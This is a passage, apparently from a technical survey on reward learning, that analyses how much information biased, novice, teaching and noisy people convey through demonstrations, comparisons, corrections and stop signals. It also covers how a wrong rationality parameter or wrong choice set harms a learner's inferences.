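In simulations from 2021, Chan and colleagues generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Each action could lead to two next states. Three states gave a reward, each with four possible values, making 64 possible utility functions. A learner that knew the simulated person's exact bias watched them for 3, 15 or 30 steps and updated its beliefs about their utility function. With 30 steps, every bias except unequal treatment of gains and losses had at least one setting at which the learner did better than with a perfectly rational person. A strong optimist was the most informative, followed by someone who thinks events are much more random than they are, and then a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10.

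These rankings use the best setting of each bias. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made the person less informative than a rational one. The simulations therefore show that a biased person can reveal more than a perfectly rational one, but not that a typical biased person does.

A grid example in the same paper shows how a bias can help the learner. A rational planner always takes a detour round a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, whether the smaller one is worth 0 or 1. A planner who looks only five steps ahead takes the smaller, nearer reward if it is worth anything. The learner can therefore find out whether the smaller reward is worth 0 or 1 only from the short-sighted planner's route.

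Chan and colleagues found the same effect in simulated driving. A driver who wants to keep up a certain speed has to merge into a lane with two slower cars. The learner knows everything about the driver's utility function except the weight on speed, which has four equally likely values, so it starts with 2 bits, or 1.386 nats, of uncertainty. The paper gives its results in nats:

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gain (nats) | In bits |
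|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

Drivers who looked seven steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever their weight on speed. At the shorter horizons, drivers with a high enough weight on speed went off the road to overtake the front car. The information gains are consistent with two of the four weights leading to overtaking at horizon 3 and one at horizon 5, since learning which group the driver belongs to would then give 1 bit at horizon 3 and 0.81 bits at horizon 5.

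More information did not always lead to better driving. Chan and colleagues also tried a second method, which estimates one set of weights instead of a full posterior. They then measured how well a car drove using those weights, on a scale where the best possible driving scores 1. The car scored 0.94 when the weights were learned from a driver with horizon 3, 0.98 with horizon 5 and 0.86 with horizon 7. They started the search from the true weights to help it avoid poor local solutions, so a learner that doesn't have the true weights would probably do worse.

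### Information in a policy and in observed acts

Chan and colleagues also prove two results about how large the advantage of irrationality can be. Both concern the mutual information between the utility function and the person's whole *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

According to the first, there are decision problems of any size in which a perfect maximiser's policy reveals nothing and some other fixed rule of behaviour reveals as much as any such rule could. To prove this, let one action always be worth θ, a positive whole number, and the others nothing. A maximiser takes that action in every state, whatever θ is. With |A| actions and |S| states, there are |A|^|S| ways to assign one action to each state, and an irrational person could use a different assignment for each value of θ up to that number. With two actions and ten states, this code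 has 1,024 entries and reveals 10 bits. Chan and colleagues concede that this kind of irrationality is contrived.

The second result is about the ordinary Boltzmann model. Suppose a single state has two actions, one worth θ and the other worth 0, where θ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to N. A maximiser again always takes the first action, which reveals nothing about θ. The Boltzmann person takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ. Someone who knew β and this exact probability could solve for θ, so the policy provides the full log₂ N bits of information about θ.

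But nobody observes a probability directly. With N = 8 and β = 1, the policy carries 3 bits and a single choice carries 0.086 bits. Most of the remaining information is extremely hard to obtain. For example, in 10,000 choices, the person would take the worse action about 9 times if θ were 7 and about 3 times if it were 8. The result therefore applies to unlimited data, much like the identifiability results of Skalse and colleagues, and is weak evidence about what a learner can gain from a few dozen answers. The simulations are better evidence for that, since they measured what the learner gained from at most 30 steps.

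Knowing β exactly matters just as much, because choices of this kind identify only the product of β and θ. Chan and colleagues say that a learner needs a precise model of the irrationality to benefit from it, and an inaccurate model can harm learning more than the bias would have helped.

Even if we know β and the whole policy, we usually can't determine the utility function exactly. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann policy determines the utility function except for two kinds of change. One is *potential shaping*, the addition of γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) described earlier. The other redistributes utility among an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's expected utility. A perfect maximiser's policy gives less information. According to Skalse and Abate, a policy that gives some probability to every best action, and none to any other, determines the utility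 function only up to changes that preserve which actions are best.

A learner can copy a maximiser as long as its surroundings stay the same. As before, the ambiguity matters once they change, and Chan and colleagues give an example. At first, one action always leads to a state worth θ, and everyone takes it. Later, that action leads to a state worth nothing, while the other leads to the state worth θ with probability 2/7 and otherwise to a state worth −1. The second action then has an expected utility of (2θ − 5)/7, so it is worth taking only if θ is at least 3. A learner that had watched a maximiser would not know which action to take.

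### People who are still learning

People who are new to a task also depart from perfect rationality, in a way that changes over time. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) measures the information in a series of observed attempts instead of a whole policy. In its simplest example, one action usually yields an apple and the other usually yields a banana, and the learner has to infer which fruit the person prefers. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and knows the odds, their choices reveal less the closer the odds are to 50–50, and nothing at 50–50. A beginner chooses randomly at first, then tends to repeat an action that produced the preferred fruit and to switch after getting the other one. This reveals the preference even at 50–50 odds, provided the learner sees which fruit came out.

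Changes in behaviour can also reveal information that a fixed policy does not. Giles and Chan built an environment with four utility functions that all produce the same Boltzmann policy. The learner learned nothing from watching 500 attempts by a person with that policy. With a simulated beginner at β = 5, the learner became certain of the true utility function, because the beginner reacted to the rewards themselves while working out what to do.

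On a less artificial grid with 25 utility functions, the beginner could be more informative than the experienced Boltzmann person at β = 2, but the experienced person was more informative at β = 10. Both gave weaker signals at β = 2. A little noise may make feedback more informative than no noise, as in the simulations by Chan and colleagues, but with realistic amounts of data, a lot of noise mostly makes it less informative.

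### People who choose in order to teach

So far, the feedback giver has pursued the task while the learner watched. Someone who knows that the learner is watching may behave differently. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may use the pavement but doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. A person walks to a goal that both routes reach equally well.

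Someone who simply maximises utility is equally likely to take either route if grass is fine, and stays on the pavement if it isn't. With an even prior, their walk gives the robot 0.31 bits. A teacher always walks on the grass if it is fine, to show the robot that it is. If the robot knows this, it gains the full 1 bit, because even a walk on the pavement shows that grass is not fine. Both people are perfectly rational about the walk itself and differ only in how they choose between equally good routes, which a value of β cannot describe.

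Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper they first presented in 2016, propose a response model for teachers. It starts from a naive observer who takes a demonstration d as ordinary behaviour and updates by Bayes' rule to P(θ | d). The teacher then picks demonstrations according to how strongly they would convince this observer:

P(d | θ) = P(θ | d)^α / Σ P(θ | d′)^α, summing over the possible demonstrations d′.

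At α = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as α grows without limit the teacher always picks the most convincing demonstration. In the grass example, the naive observer would be certain that grass is fine after seeing a walk on it, and would assign a probability of 1/3 to grass being fine after seeing a walk on the pavement. A teacher with α = 1 who doesn't mind the grass therefore walks on it three quarters of the time, and the teacher's choice of walk carries 0.55 bits.

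Ho and colleagues tested the model in 2016 with two experiments of 60 people each. In the first, people moved to one of three goals on a grid, either to reach it or to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, one route made the intended goal clearer. People took that route on an average of 1.8 out of 3 attempts when showing and 1.1 when simply doing the task. In the second experiment, each of three tile colours was either safe or lost people points, which gives eight possible utility functions. People who were showing visited a wider range of safe colours and returned to tiles more often, 1.4 times on average compared with 0.1 for people simply doing the task. Both groups won as many points, since detours over safe tiles lost them none.

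Ho and colleagues also checked whether this behaviour was just noise. Even with no limit on its randomness, the ordinary Boltzmann model was a worse fit than the teaching model to the demonstrations of people who were showing.

A learner can benefit from teaching without recognising it as teaching. In the same study, a standard algorithm that assumed ordinary behaviour recovered the weights on the tile colours more accurately from showing than from doing. The walk on the grass illustrates why, since a robot that takes the walk at face value still improves its log score by 0.71 on average when the teacher always signals, compared with 0.31 when it watches an ordinary walker.

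Milli and Dragan prove a general version of this for any measure of success that the person and the learner share. By their definition, a teacher does at least as well as an ordinary demonstrator when the learner takes behaviour at face value. Switching the learner to the best response to the teacher cannot make the result worse. If the measure is the log score, a teacher's behaviour therefore carries at least as much mutual information as ordinary behaviour. The learner can use all of this information only if it has the right model of the teacher. On real demonstrations, a learner that assumed teaching did no better than one that took behaviour at face value, even when people were trying to teach.

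Teachers may also have goals other than conveying information. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) models an expert who advises a novice mushroom picker and wants the novice to pick well over the next H patches. The expert can name a mushroom to pick or describe what a feature is worth, for instance that blue ones are worth −2. There are six features, and if each is equally likely to have any of five values, every true description carries log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. An expert who cared only about bits would be indifferent between these descriptions, but the modeled expert says whatever most improves the novice's choices. If H is small, that is usually an instruction, because it settles what to pick from the current patch. If H is large, descriptions work better because they also apply to patches that neither has seen. In a 2022 experiment, this model predicted what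 people said, and a listener that reasoned about the speaker's aim recovered the speaker's utility function.

People who teach by praise and criticism do not seem to maximise information. In *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, Sarin and Cushman (2023) asked 243 people to guide a simulated learner to one of 64 objects, which differed in six features. The object the learner chose on its fourth attempt always had two correct features, but it related to the earlier attempts in one of three ways, depending on the group of teachers. Teachers who wanted to convey as much information as possible should have been most positive when both correct features were new. Instead, they were most negative in that case, with an average rating of −1.32 on a scale from −2 to 2. They were least negative, at −0.27, when the learner had kept a feature it had already got right twice. Sarin and Cushman suggest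 that teachers first try to establish common ground, since they cannot be sure what the learner has understood. The object was worth the same number of points in all three cases, so the ratings depended on the learner's history as well as on the utility function. A learner that treated each rating as an independent answer would therefore have the wrong response model.

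## Comparing demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stop signals

A learner that can request several kinds of feedback has to choose between them. Studies disagree about whether a demonstration or a comparison is more informative, even when the learner knows β exactly. The studies differ in how many answers the learner gets, how often the person errs and how the learner picks its questions, and changing any of these can reverse the ranking.

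### People who make no mistakes

The three holiday cities show how the better type of feedback can change from one answer to the next. Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to all six preference orders of Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam, so it starts with log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits of uncertainty. In a demonstration the person picks freely among the three cities, and in a comparison they pick between two.

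| Answers collected | Information (bits) |
|---|---|
| One comparison | 1 |
| One demonstration | 1.58 |
| Two demonstrations | 1.58 |
| Two comparisons | 1.92 |
| A comparison, then a demonstration | 1.92 |
| A demonstration, then a comparison | 2.58 |

The first demonstration reveals the person's favourite city, and further demonstrations only repeat it. A comparison of the other two cities then gives the full ranking of all three. If the comparison comes first, the learner doesn't yet know which two cities to ask about, and the demonstration partly repeats what the comparison revealed.

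In 2020, Jeon and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger experiment. They built eight grid worlds of 25 by 25 cells, four for learning and four for testing. The utility of a cell depended on the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour, with unknown weights. The simulated person made no mistakes, so each answer ruled out every set of weights inconsistent with it. In each of ten rounds, the learner could request a demonstration between a given start and goal, or a comparison of two trajectories. It chose whichever it expected to leave the smaller region of possible weights.

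On average over 50 true utility functions, demonstrations were the better feedback to request at first, but their benefit soon levelled off. Comparisons narrowed the region more slowly but for longer. A learner that could use both types ended with a smaller region and lower regret in the test worlds than one limited to demonstrations. It reached that result in fewer rounds than one limited to comparisons.

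The scoring slightly favoured demonstrations. The learner scored a demonstration by the average size of the region it would leave, but a comparison by the larger of the two regions its answers could leave. The average and the larger size are equal when a comparison splits the region in half, so the difference in scoring matters only if no such comparison is available.

Jeon and colleagues also worked through an example in which a robot arm had to balance efficient movement against its distances from a person and a table. The designer first wrote down weights that gave good paths in two training scenes. Many other weights gave the same paths there but bad ones in two new scenes. The person then provided an improved trajectory, which ruled out weights that sacrificed too much efficiency to keep the arm near the table. After one comparison, the only weights left were those that gave the right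 path in all four scenes.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* proves that collecting demonstrations before comparisons gives at least as much information as the reverse order. The robot in that paper does not influence the demonstrations, so they are the same in either order, but it can choose comparisons that address what the demonstrations left uncertain. The theorem only covers the best order for a robot that will collect both. It would hold even if the demonstrations were very noisy, so it doesn't show that a demonstration carries more information than a comparison.

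### Every possible answer

Larian and colleagues asked in July 2026 what would remain uncertain if a person who never errs gave every possible answer of one type. They proved that comparisons leave a strictly smaller region of possible weights than demonstrations, corrections or stop signals do.

The proof treats the other three types as restricted comparisons. A demonstration ranks the best trajectory above the alternatives from the same starting point. A correction ranks two trajectories with the same start, and a stop ranks a trajectory against a halted version of itself. Someone who can compare any two trajectories can give all of these answers, and can also rank two poor trajectories or two that start in different places. The region is strictly smaller only if at least one of these extra comparisons reveals something that the other type does not already imply.

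The result follows almost directly from these definitions, so it doesn't show how many comparisons the learner would need. If a million trajectories share a starting point, one demonstration provides the same information as 999,999 comparisons, all with the same winner, out of about 500 billion possible pairs.

Larian and colleagues also tested 1 to 20 random queries of each type on a grid with two unknown weights, repeating the draw 100 times. Demonstrations left the smallest region at every number of queries, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. By 15 to 20 queries, comparisons left a region almost as small as demonstrations did, while the regions for corrections and stops levelled off at much larger sizes.

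With unlimited answers on the same grid, the order from smallest region to largest was comparisons, corrections, demonstrations, stops. Corrections overtake demonstrations because they can rank two poor trajectories, whereas demonstrations show only the best one. Stops stay last because each one concerns only the features the robot meets on a single path, so stopping a robot whose path never crosses grass gives no information about grass.

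With unlimited data, comparisons are also more informative than demonstrations if people make Boltzmann errors with a known β. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of trajectory fragments rule out potential shaping, which a Boltzmann policy leaves open.

### People who make mistakes

When a person who errs gives a single answer, the ranking of feedback types depends on β. In 2022, Ghosal and colleagues simulated people on 10 by 10 grids with cells of four colours. The learner had 1,000 candidate utility functions, which differed in how much each colour was worth. For each value of β, the researchers looked for the most informative starting cell for a demonstration, pair of trajectories for a comparison and path on which to let the person call a stop. Demonstrations carried the most information at high β, but comparisons carried more than demonstrations at low β, even though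 β was the same for both. The advantage of comparisons surprised the researchers, because a demonstrator chooses among far more options.

They explained the result with a small model, which we can work through with numbers. Suppose a person cares about either the speed of a robot or its height above the table, and wants either more of it or less. That makes four equally likely candidates, or 2 bits of uncertainty. Each candidate has one bold option that suits it and five cautious ones, so there are 24 options altogether. For a person who cares about speed, the utilities are:

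- 2 for the bold option in the direction they want and −2 for the bold option in the opposite direction
- 1 for a cautious option in the direction they want and −1 for a cautious option in the opposite direction
- 0.5 for any option that concerns height

The same holds with speed and height swapped. A demonstrator picks from all 24 options. For the comparison, the learner can offer two opposite bold options, such as much faster and much slower, or one bold option for each property, such as much faster and much higher. The table gives the information in bits.

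| β | Demonstration | Faster or slower? | Faster or higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Infinity | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Ghosal and colleagues analysed only comparisons of opposite options, and demonstrations become more informative than these at a β of about 1.2. If the learner switches to asking "faster or higher?", a demonstration is more informative only when β is above about 1.6. The β at which demonstrations become more informative therefore depends on which comparisons the learner considers.

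At low β, the earlier rule gives the information in a comparison as β²/8 times the variance of the utility gap. For "faster or slower?" the gap is 4, −4, 0 or 0, depending on the candidate, so the variance is 8 and the answer carries β² nats. For a choice among many options whose average utility is the same under every candidate, the rule becomes

I ≈ (β²/2) × the average, over the options, of the variance of each option's utility across the candidates.

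A bold option has a utility of 2, −2, 0.5 or 0.5, with a variance of 2.06. A cautious option has a utility of 1, −1, 0.5 or 0.5, with a variance of 0.56. Only one option in six is bold, so the average variance is 0.81. A demonstration therefore carries 0.41β² nats, less than half as much as the comparison.

The cautious options make the demonstration less informative. At β = 1, a demonstrator picks a cautious option 75% of the time, and that choice leaves the learner with 1.77 of its 2 bits of uncertainty. A bold choice leaves 1.28 bits. The comparison removes the cautious options, so the person has to give a more revealing answer. This advantage disappears at high β, because a demonstrator nearly always picks the bold option that suits them, which shows both what they care about and in which direction. Half the time, the question "faster or slower?" is about a property the person does not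 care about, so their answer is random. Ghosal and colleagues note that if there were only one property, the learner could not ask about the wrong one, and the comparison would be more informative than the demonstration at every finite β.

To beat a demonstration at low β, a comparison must also have a utility gap that varies at least about twice as much as that of a typical pair. The gap for "faster or slower?" varies nearly five times as much. The factor of two arises because the average variance among a set of options equals half the average squared difference between pairs of them, including each option paired with itself. At low β, a choice among k options therefore carries 2 − 2/k times as much information as a comparison of two of those options picked at random. In the small model, a demonstration carries 0.41β² nats and a random comparison carries 0.21β².

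Using the same β for demonstrations and comparisons does not make them equally reliable. At β = 1, a demonstrator picks the best of the 24 options only 17% of the time, while someone who cares about speed answers "faster or slower?" correctly 98% of the time. Real people may also have a different β for each type. In a 2022 study by Ghosal and colleagues, seven people answered comparisons almost perfectly but had trouble with demonstrations, which they gave under time pressure with controls designed to be difficult. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that reliability can also change during a session, such as when people get tired, so it may be worth switching types partway through.

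### How the conditions change the ranking

These results fit together once the conditions are set side by side.

| Number of answers | Mistakes | Questions | Better type |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | Best available | Demonstration |
| One | Many | Best available | Comparison |
| One | Many | Random | Demonstration |
| Up to 20 | None | Random | Demonstration |
| Unlimited | None | All of them | Comparison |

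The first row applies to a learner that starts out knowing little. Once it can predict which trajectory the person would demonstrate, it learns more from a comparison than from another demonstration, as in the later rounds of the experiment by Jeon and colleagues. The second row requires a comparison that is more informative than the average pair, as in the small model. The common practice of starting with demonstrations and then fine-tuning with comparisons therefore suits reliable people. If the demonstrator is very unreliable, a learner that can design good comparisons may do better to start with them.

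Larian and colleagues also tried simulated worlds in which a robot had to reach a goal without stepping in lava, and tested the learned utility functions on layouts the learner had not seen. When queries were chosen at random, stops even led to lower regret than comparisons. People stopped the robot when it was about to enter the lava, the outcome that mattered most to them, while two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava.

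When a program chose the worlds and the queries instead, every type of feedback led to regret close to zero on the unseen layouts. The types differed mainly in how many worlds the program needed. In the lava task, it used an average of 5.5 worlds for demonstrations, 6.9 for corrections, 7.5 for comparisons and 12.0 for stops. But the program knew the true utility function, as a teacher would. A learner has to choose its questions without that knowledge, so we shouldn't expect it to do as well.

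### Six types of feedback in larger tasks

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared feedback types by how well an agent performed after training on them. They simulated feedback in ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. Besides comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, they used ratings from 1 to 10 and two kinds of description. One gave the average reward for a group of similar states and actions, and the other identified the better of two such groups. For each type, they trained a neural reward model on 10,000 examples and then trained an agent on that model.

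The two kinds of description generally produced the best agents when the feedback had no errors, although demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. Comparisons had no general advantage over the other types. When Metz and colleagues added errors, reward models trained on descriptions were less affected than those trained on ratings or comparisons. Moderate errors made the reward models less accurate but sometimes improved the agents, especially those trained on corrections.

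These results are weak evidence of how many bits each type of feedback carries. The accuracy of a reward model only weakly predicted its agent's performance. On a simulated humanoid, for example, some agents came close to expert performance with reward models that correlated poorly with the true reward. The response models also differed in how much information they could extract from the feedback. A description gave the learner a number, which can carry more than 1 bit, and the groups covered the whole range of recorded behaviour. The learner treated a demonstration as a comparison with random behaviour, so it ignored the better-than-random alternatives that the demonstrator had also turned down. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from real people.

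### When people step in and what they change

The information in a correction or a stop depends heavily on which options the learner assumes the person had. A stop carries at most 1 bit if the person only chooses whether to stop, but up to 4.7 bits if they choose among the 26 possible moments on a path of 25 steps, as Ghosal and colleagues assume.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tested how much the timing of a correction reveals. They used 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. From each correction they derived two sets of comparisons. For the first, they assumed that the person's motion was better than what the robot had been about to do. For the second, they used only the robot's behaviour before the person stepped in, and assumed that it had been getting steadily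 worse.

They trained models on some of the corrections and used the models to infer the robot's intended goal from the rest. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the inferred goal and a narrow distribution around the true one, where lower is better. The figures below come from the tests they used to select their models.

| How the learner uses a correction | Divergence |
|---|---|
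| One comparison between the whole corrected motion and the whole planned motion | 0.70 |
| Comparisons between the two motions at 30 points along the way | 0.07 |
| Only the decline before the person stepped in | 0.16 |

A learner that reduces a correction to a single comparison, as Larian and colleagues do, may therefore lose much of its information. The 30 comparisons are far from independent because they come from one motion, so they do not carry 30 times as much information as one comparison. Timing was the more useful signal for predicting when a person would next intervene. Using both signals worked well for both tasks, but was not significantly better than using the best single signal for either.

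### The choice of type as evidence

So far, the learner has chosen which type of feedback to request. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) makes this choice by considering each type's expected information, the effort it takes, and the probability that the person will respond. If the person chooses the type instead, their choice is also evidence about the utility function.

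The Boltzmann model that Jeon and colleagues proposed for this choice is:

P(type i | θ) = exp(β₀ uᵢ) / Σ exp(β₀ uⱼ), summing over the types available.

Here uᵢ is the utility the person can expect from using type i, allowing for their mistakes in carrying it out, and β₀ measures how well they choose between types. The learner multiplies this probability by the probability of the particular answer.

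Suppose a robot is wandering away from its goal, and the only route to the goal crosses some lava. The robot assigns a probability of 50% to the lava being harmful to it. A person can switch the robot off, which has a utility of 0, or push it onto the route across the lava. Pushing it has a utility of 2 if the lava is harmless and −2 if it is harmful. If the robot carries on wandering, the utility is −1 either way.

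A learner that looks only at the choice between "off" and "carry on" learns nothing about the lava when the person switches the robot off, because stopping is better by 1 in both cases. But the person could also have pushed the robot towards the goal. If β₀ = 1 and the person makes no mistakes within each type of feedback, they switch the robot off 12% of the time if the lava is harmless and 88% of the time if it is harmful. Being switched off then raises the robot's probability that the lava is harmful from 0.5 to 0.88. On average, the choice of feedback type gives 0.47 bits of information about the lava.

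In 2020, Jeon and colleagues tested this idea in a grid world with lava, where a simulated person could correct the robot or switch it off. In one layout, every correction led through lava, so switching off was the better choice. The robot became more confident that lava was bad if it took into account that the person could have corrected it. In another layout, a correction was better, and the robot could infer that reaching the goal mattered to the person because they had not switched it off. Taking into account the option the person had not chosen lowered the robot's regret in new environments, and the benefit grew with β₀.

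People may also be able to change the scene instead of pushing the robot, as in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026). Someone who moves a vase out of the way has chosen not to change the robot's path, which could suggest that they were happy with it. It could also mean that the vase was easier to move than the robot, and Jeon and colleagues note that effort may influence which type of feedback a person chooses.

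The learner can also read too much into the choice of feedback type. In the lava example, a person who always uses the off switch out of habit would leave the robot 88% sure that the lava is harmful, even though the habit carries no information about the lava. Jeon and colleagues simulated errors in β₀ and found that they worsened the robot's beliefs and regret most when the person chose the type at random and the robot assumed otherwise. When the person did take the outcome into account, even a fairly inaccurate β₀ changed the robot's beliefs very little. Jeon and colleagues suggest ignoring the choice of type when people seem to be bad at making it.

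## What happens when the assumed rationality is wrong

So far, the learner's model of how the person answers has been correct. A learner with the wrong model can still compute mutual information, but the result is only the information gain expected under that model. The actual gain depends on how the person really answers, and it can be negative.

### The penalty for a wrong model

Write P for probabilities under the true response model and Q for probabilities under the learner's, with the same prior P(θ) in both. If θ is the true utility function, an answer c changes the learner's log score by log₂ [Q(θ | c) / P(θ)]. The average of this over the utility functions and answers that really occur is

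Real gain = Σ P(θ, c) log₂ [Q(θ | c) / P(θ)], summing over θ and c.

Multiplying and dividing by the correct posterior P(θ | c) inside the logarithm splits the sum in two:

Real gain = I(θ; C) − Σ P(c) K(c), where K(c) = Σ P(θ | c) log₂ [P(θ | c) / Q(θ | c)].

The first term is the true mutual information. K(c) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learner's posterior from the correct one after answer c. This divergence is never negative, so no wrong model does better on average than the right one. If the expected divergence exceeds the mutual information, the learner ends up worse off than if it had kept its prior.

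The table applies this to two equally likely utility functions that rank two options in opposite orders. All amounts are in bits.

| Answers really right | Learner assumes | Gain it expects | True mutual information | Penalty | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 60% | 95% | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.80 | −0.77 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

If the options are one unit apart, people who are right 55%, 60% and 95% of the time have a β of 0.20, 0.41 and 2.94. In the second row, the learner is 95% sure after a single answer. The learner's score rises from −1 to −0.07 if that answer is right, but falls to −4.32 if it is wrong, which happens 40% of the time.

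### Why overestimating β is usually worse

In this example, a learner that underestimates the person's accuracy still gains something. If answers are right with probability p and the learner assumes q, its real gain is

1 + p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂(1 − q).

This curve is zero at q = 0.5, rises to its peak at q = p and then falls, so the gain is positive when q is between 0.5 and p. It can be negative when q is above p. For example, when p is 60%, the gain turns negative once the learner assumes more than about 69%, and it falls without limit as q approaches 100%.

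Decisions can show the same asymmetry. Suppose a learner assigns a well-calibrated 90% probability to option a being better. If it treats answers that are right 60% of the time as 95% reliable, it will switch to b whenever the person picks b, and so choose correctly 60% of the time instead of 90%. If it instead treats answers that are right 95% of the time as 60% reliable, it will ignore them and choose correctly 90% of the time, when it could have reached 95%.

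More answers can make overconfidence worse before they help. The learner in the second row of the table loses 1.2 bits after ten independent answers, because it becomes nearly certain of the wrong utility function whenever most of the ten are mistakes. After 100 answers, the majority is almost always right, and the learner has gained 0.66 bits.

Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain why overestimating β does more harm:

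1. If the person never errs, the true utility function is among those that make the answer most likely, whatever β the learner assumes.
2. The learner becomes more confident as its assumed β increases.
3. If the person makes a mistake that costs them an amount L of utility, the probability of that choice under the true utility function is at most exp(−βL), where β is the assumed value.

The third is the most important and follows from the Boltzmann formula by dropping every term in the denominator except the one for the best option. At an assumed β of 3, the true utility function gives a probability of at most 5% to choosing an option one unit of utility worse than the best, so a single such mistake counts heavily against that function.

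The first proposition does not hold in general, and its proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. Suppose the learner knows that option a is better than b by either 1 or 2, the true gap is 1, and the person always picks the better option. At an assumed β of 1, the probability of picking a is 0.73 if the gap is 1 and 0.88 if it is 2, so seeing the person pick a shifts the learner towards the wrong gap, 2. The same example is an exception to the second proposition, because the learner's beliefs are split evenly between the two gaps at β = 0 and again as β goes to infinity, and it is most confident somewhere in between.

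Underestimating β can therefore mislead a learner about the strength of a preference. If the true gap is 1 and the true β is 5, the person has an 87% chance of choosing option a twenty times in a row. After such a run, a learner that assumes β = 1 would attribute the person's consistency to a strong preference and assign 98% probability to the larger gap. Ghosal and colleagues' advice to err on the low side is sound for learning which option is better, but not for learning by how much.

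### Fitting β to noisy and biased answers

In simulations from 2022, Ghosal and colleagues compared three learners on their coloured grids. The default learner assumed β = 1. The fitted learner first estimated β from a few answers that the simulated person gave under known utility functions. The third was given the exact response model. Each learner then planned with the average of its posterior, and the researchers measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is random behaviour.

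When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann model with a low β, the fitted learner did much better than the default learner and about as well as the learner with the exact model. When their β was above 1, the default was too low. As in the example of the two gaps, this made the default learner's estimates of the weights less accurate than the others' but hardly raised its regret.

The researchers also simulated people with systematic biases, who chose with β = 1 but misjudged how good each action was. The default learner therefore assumed the right amount of noise but misunderstood how people judged their actions. For demonstrations by people who gave the future too little weight, or who cared mainly about the best moment, fitting β lowered regret. With both biases, regret was 0.37 for the default learner, 0.11 for the fitted one and 0.05 for the one with the exact model. The standard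 errors were around 0.1, so the gap between the last two could be due to chance. Fitting made little difference for stop signals from short-sighted people.

With short-sighted demonstrators, lowering the default rationality to 0.5 brought the default learner closer to the fitted one, while raising it to 5 made the default learner do worse. This suggests that fitting helps partly by lowering the learner's confidence, which doesn't require identifying the bias.

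Fitting failed for people who overestimate the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones. Regret rose as the bias grew, and the fitted learner did no better than the default. Ghosal and colleagues found two reasons:

- The best-fitting β varied a lot from one utility function to another, so a value estimated under a known utility function did not carry over to the unknown one.
- When the bias was extreme, Boltzmann behaviour fitted the person's actions badly under every candidate utility function, and about equally badly under all of them. The learner then had little basis for telling the candidates apart.

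Even when the Boltzmann model fits people's behaviour closely, the learner may not be able to identify their utility function. With extremely short-sighted people, β was stable and the model fit closely, but it did so under nearly every utility function, so the learner could not tell which one was true.

When the learner also chooses which feedback to request, a wrong β can harm both that choice and the interpretation of the answer. Ghosal and colleagues separated the two effects by correcting β for one step at a time. In one test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, but the learner assumed 1 for all three. Using the true values to choose questions helped a great deal, because it led the learner to request more comparisons. In another test, demonstrations were the most reliable type, and the learner's assumed β of 10 was too high for every type. The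 learner still requested mostly demonstrations, and most of the harm came from overestimating their reliability.

The user study mentioned earlier, with seven people, easy comparisons and deliberately difficult demonstrations, gave similar results. The researchers knew the true utility function because they told each person how many points each tile colour was worth. They tested five sets of points with each person, using a β estimated from that person's answers under the other four sets. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and from a mixture that the learner chose (p = 0.0001), but made no significant difference to learning from comparisons (p = 0.34). The 35 trials were not independent, because each person contributed five. The study is good evidence that a wrong β can matter with real people, but because the demonstrations were so difficult, it doesn't show how much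 it matters in ordinary use.

### When keeping the prior would be better

Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that using a wrong model of the person could be worse than having no feedback. Their learner assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10 while observing simulated people who had the other biases in the study. Its log loss was sometimes higher than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

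In their grid world, the short-sighted planner walks to the nearby reward because it never considers the far one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann behaviour instead concludes that the far reward can't be much better, since a planner that had considered both would otherwise have gone further.

The assumed β of 10 probably made these results worse. A learner that assumes a β close to 0 barely updates its prior, so it can't do much worse than one that ignores the feedback. Chan and colleagues' comparison therefore shows the risk of using a standard model confidently. The same model with a lower β might have done better.

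Even an imperfect model of the bias helped the learner. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but had the wrong value for its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann behaviour. Chan and colleagues also simulated one person who planned only a few steps ahead and another who discounted the future too steeply, and gave the learner the model of one when it was learning from the other. It still beat the Boltzmann learner in both cases, even though the type of bias was slightly wrong.

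### Wrong choice sets

A learner can have the right β and still be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because they did not notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging.

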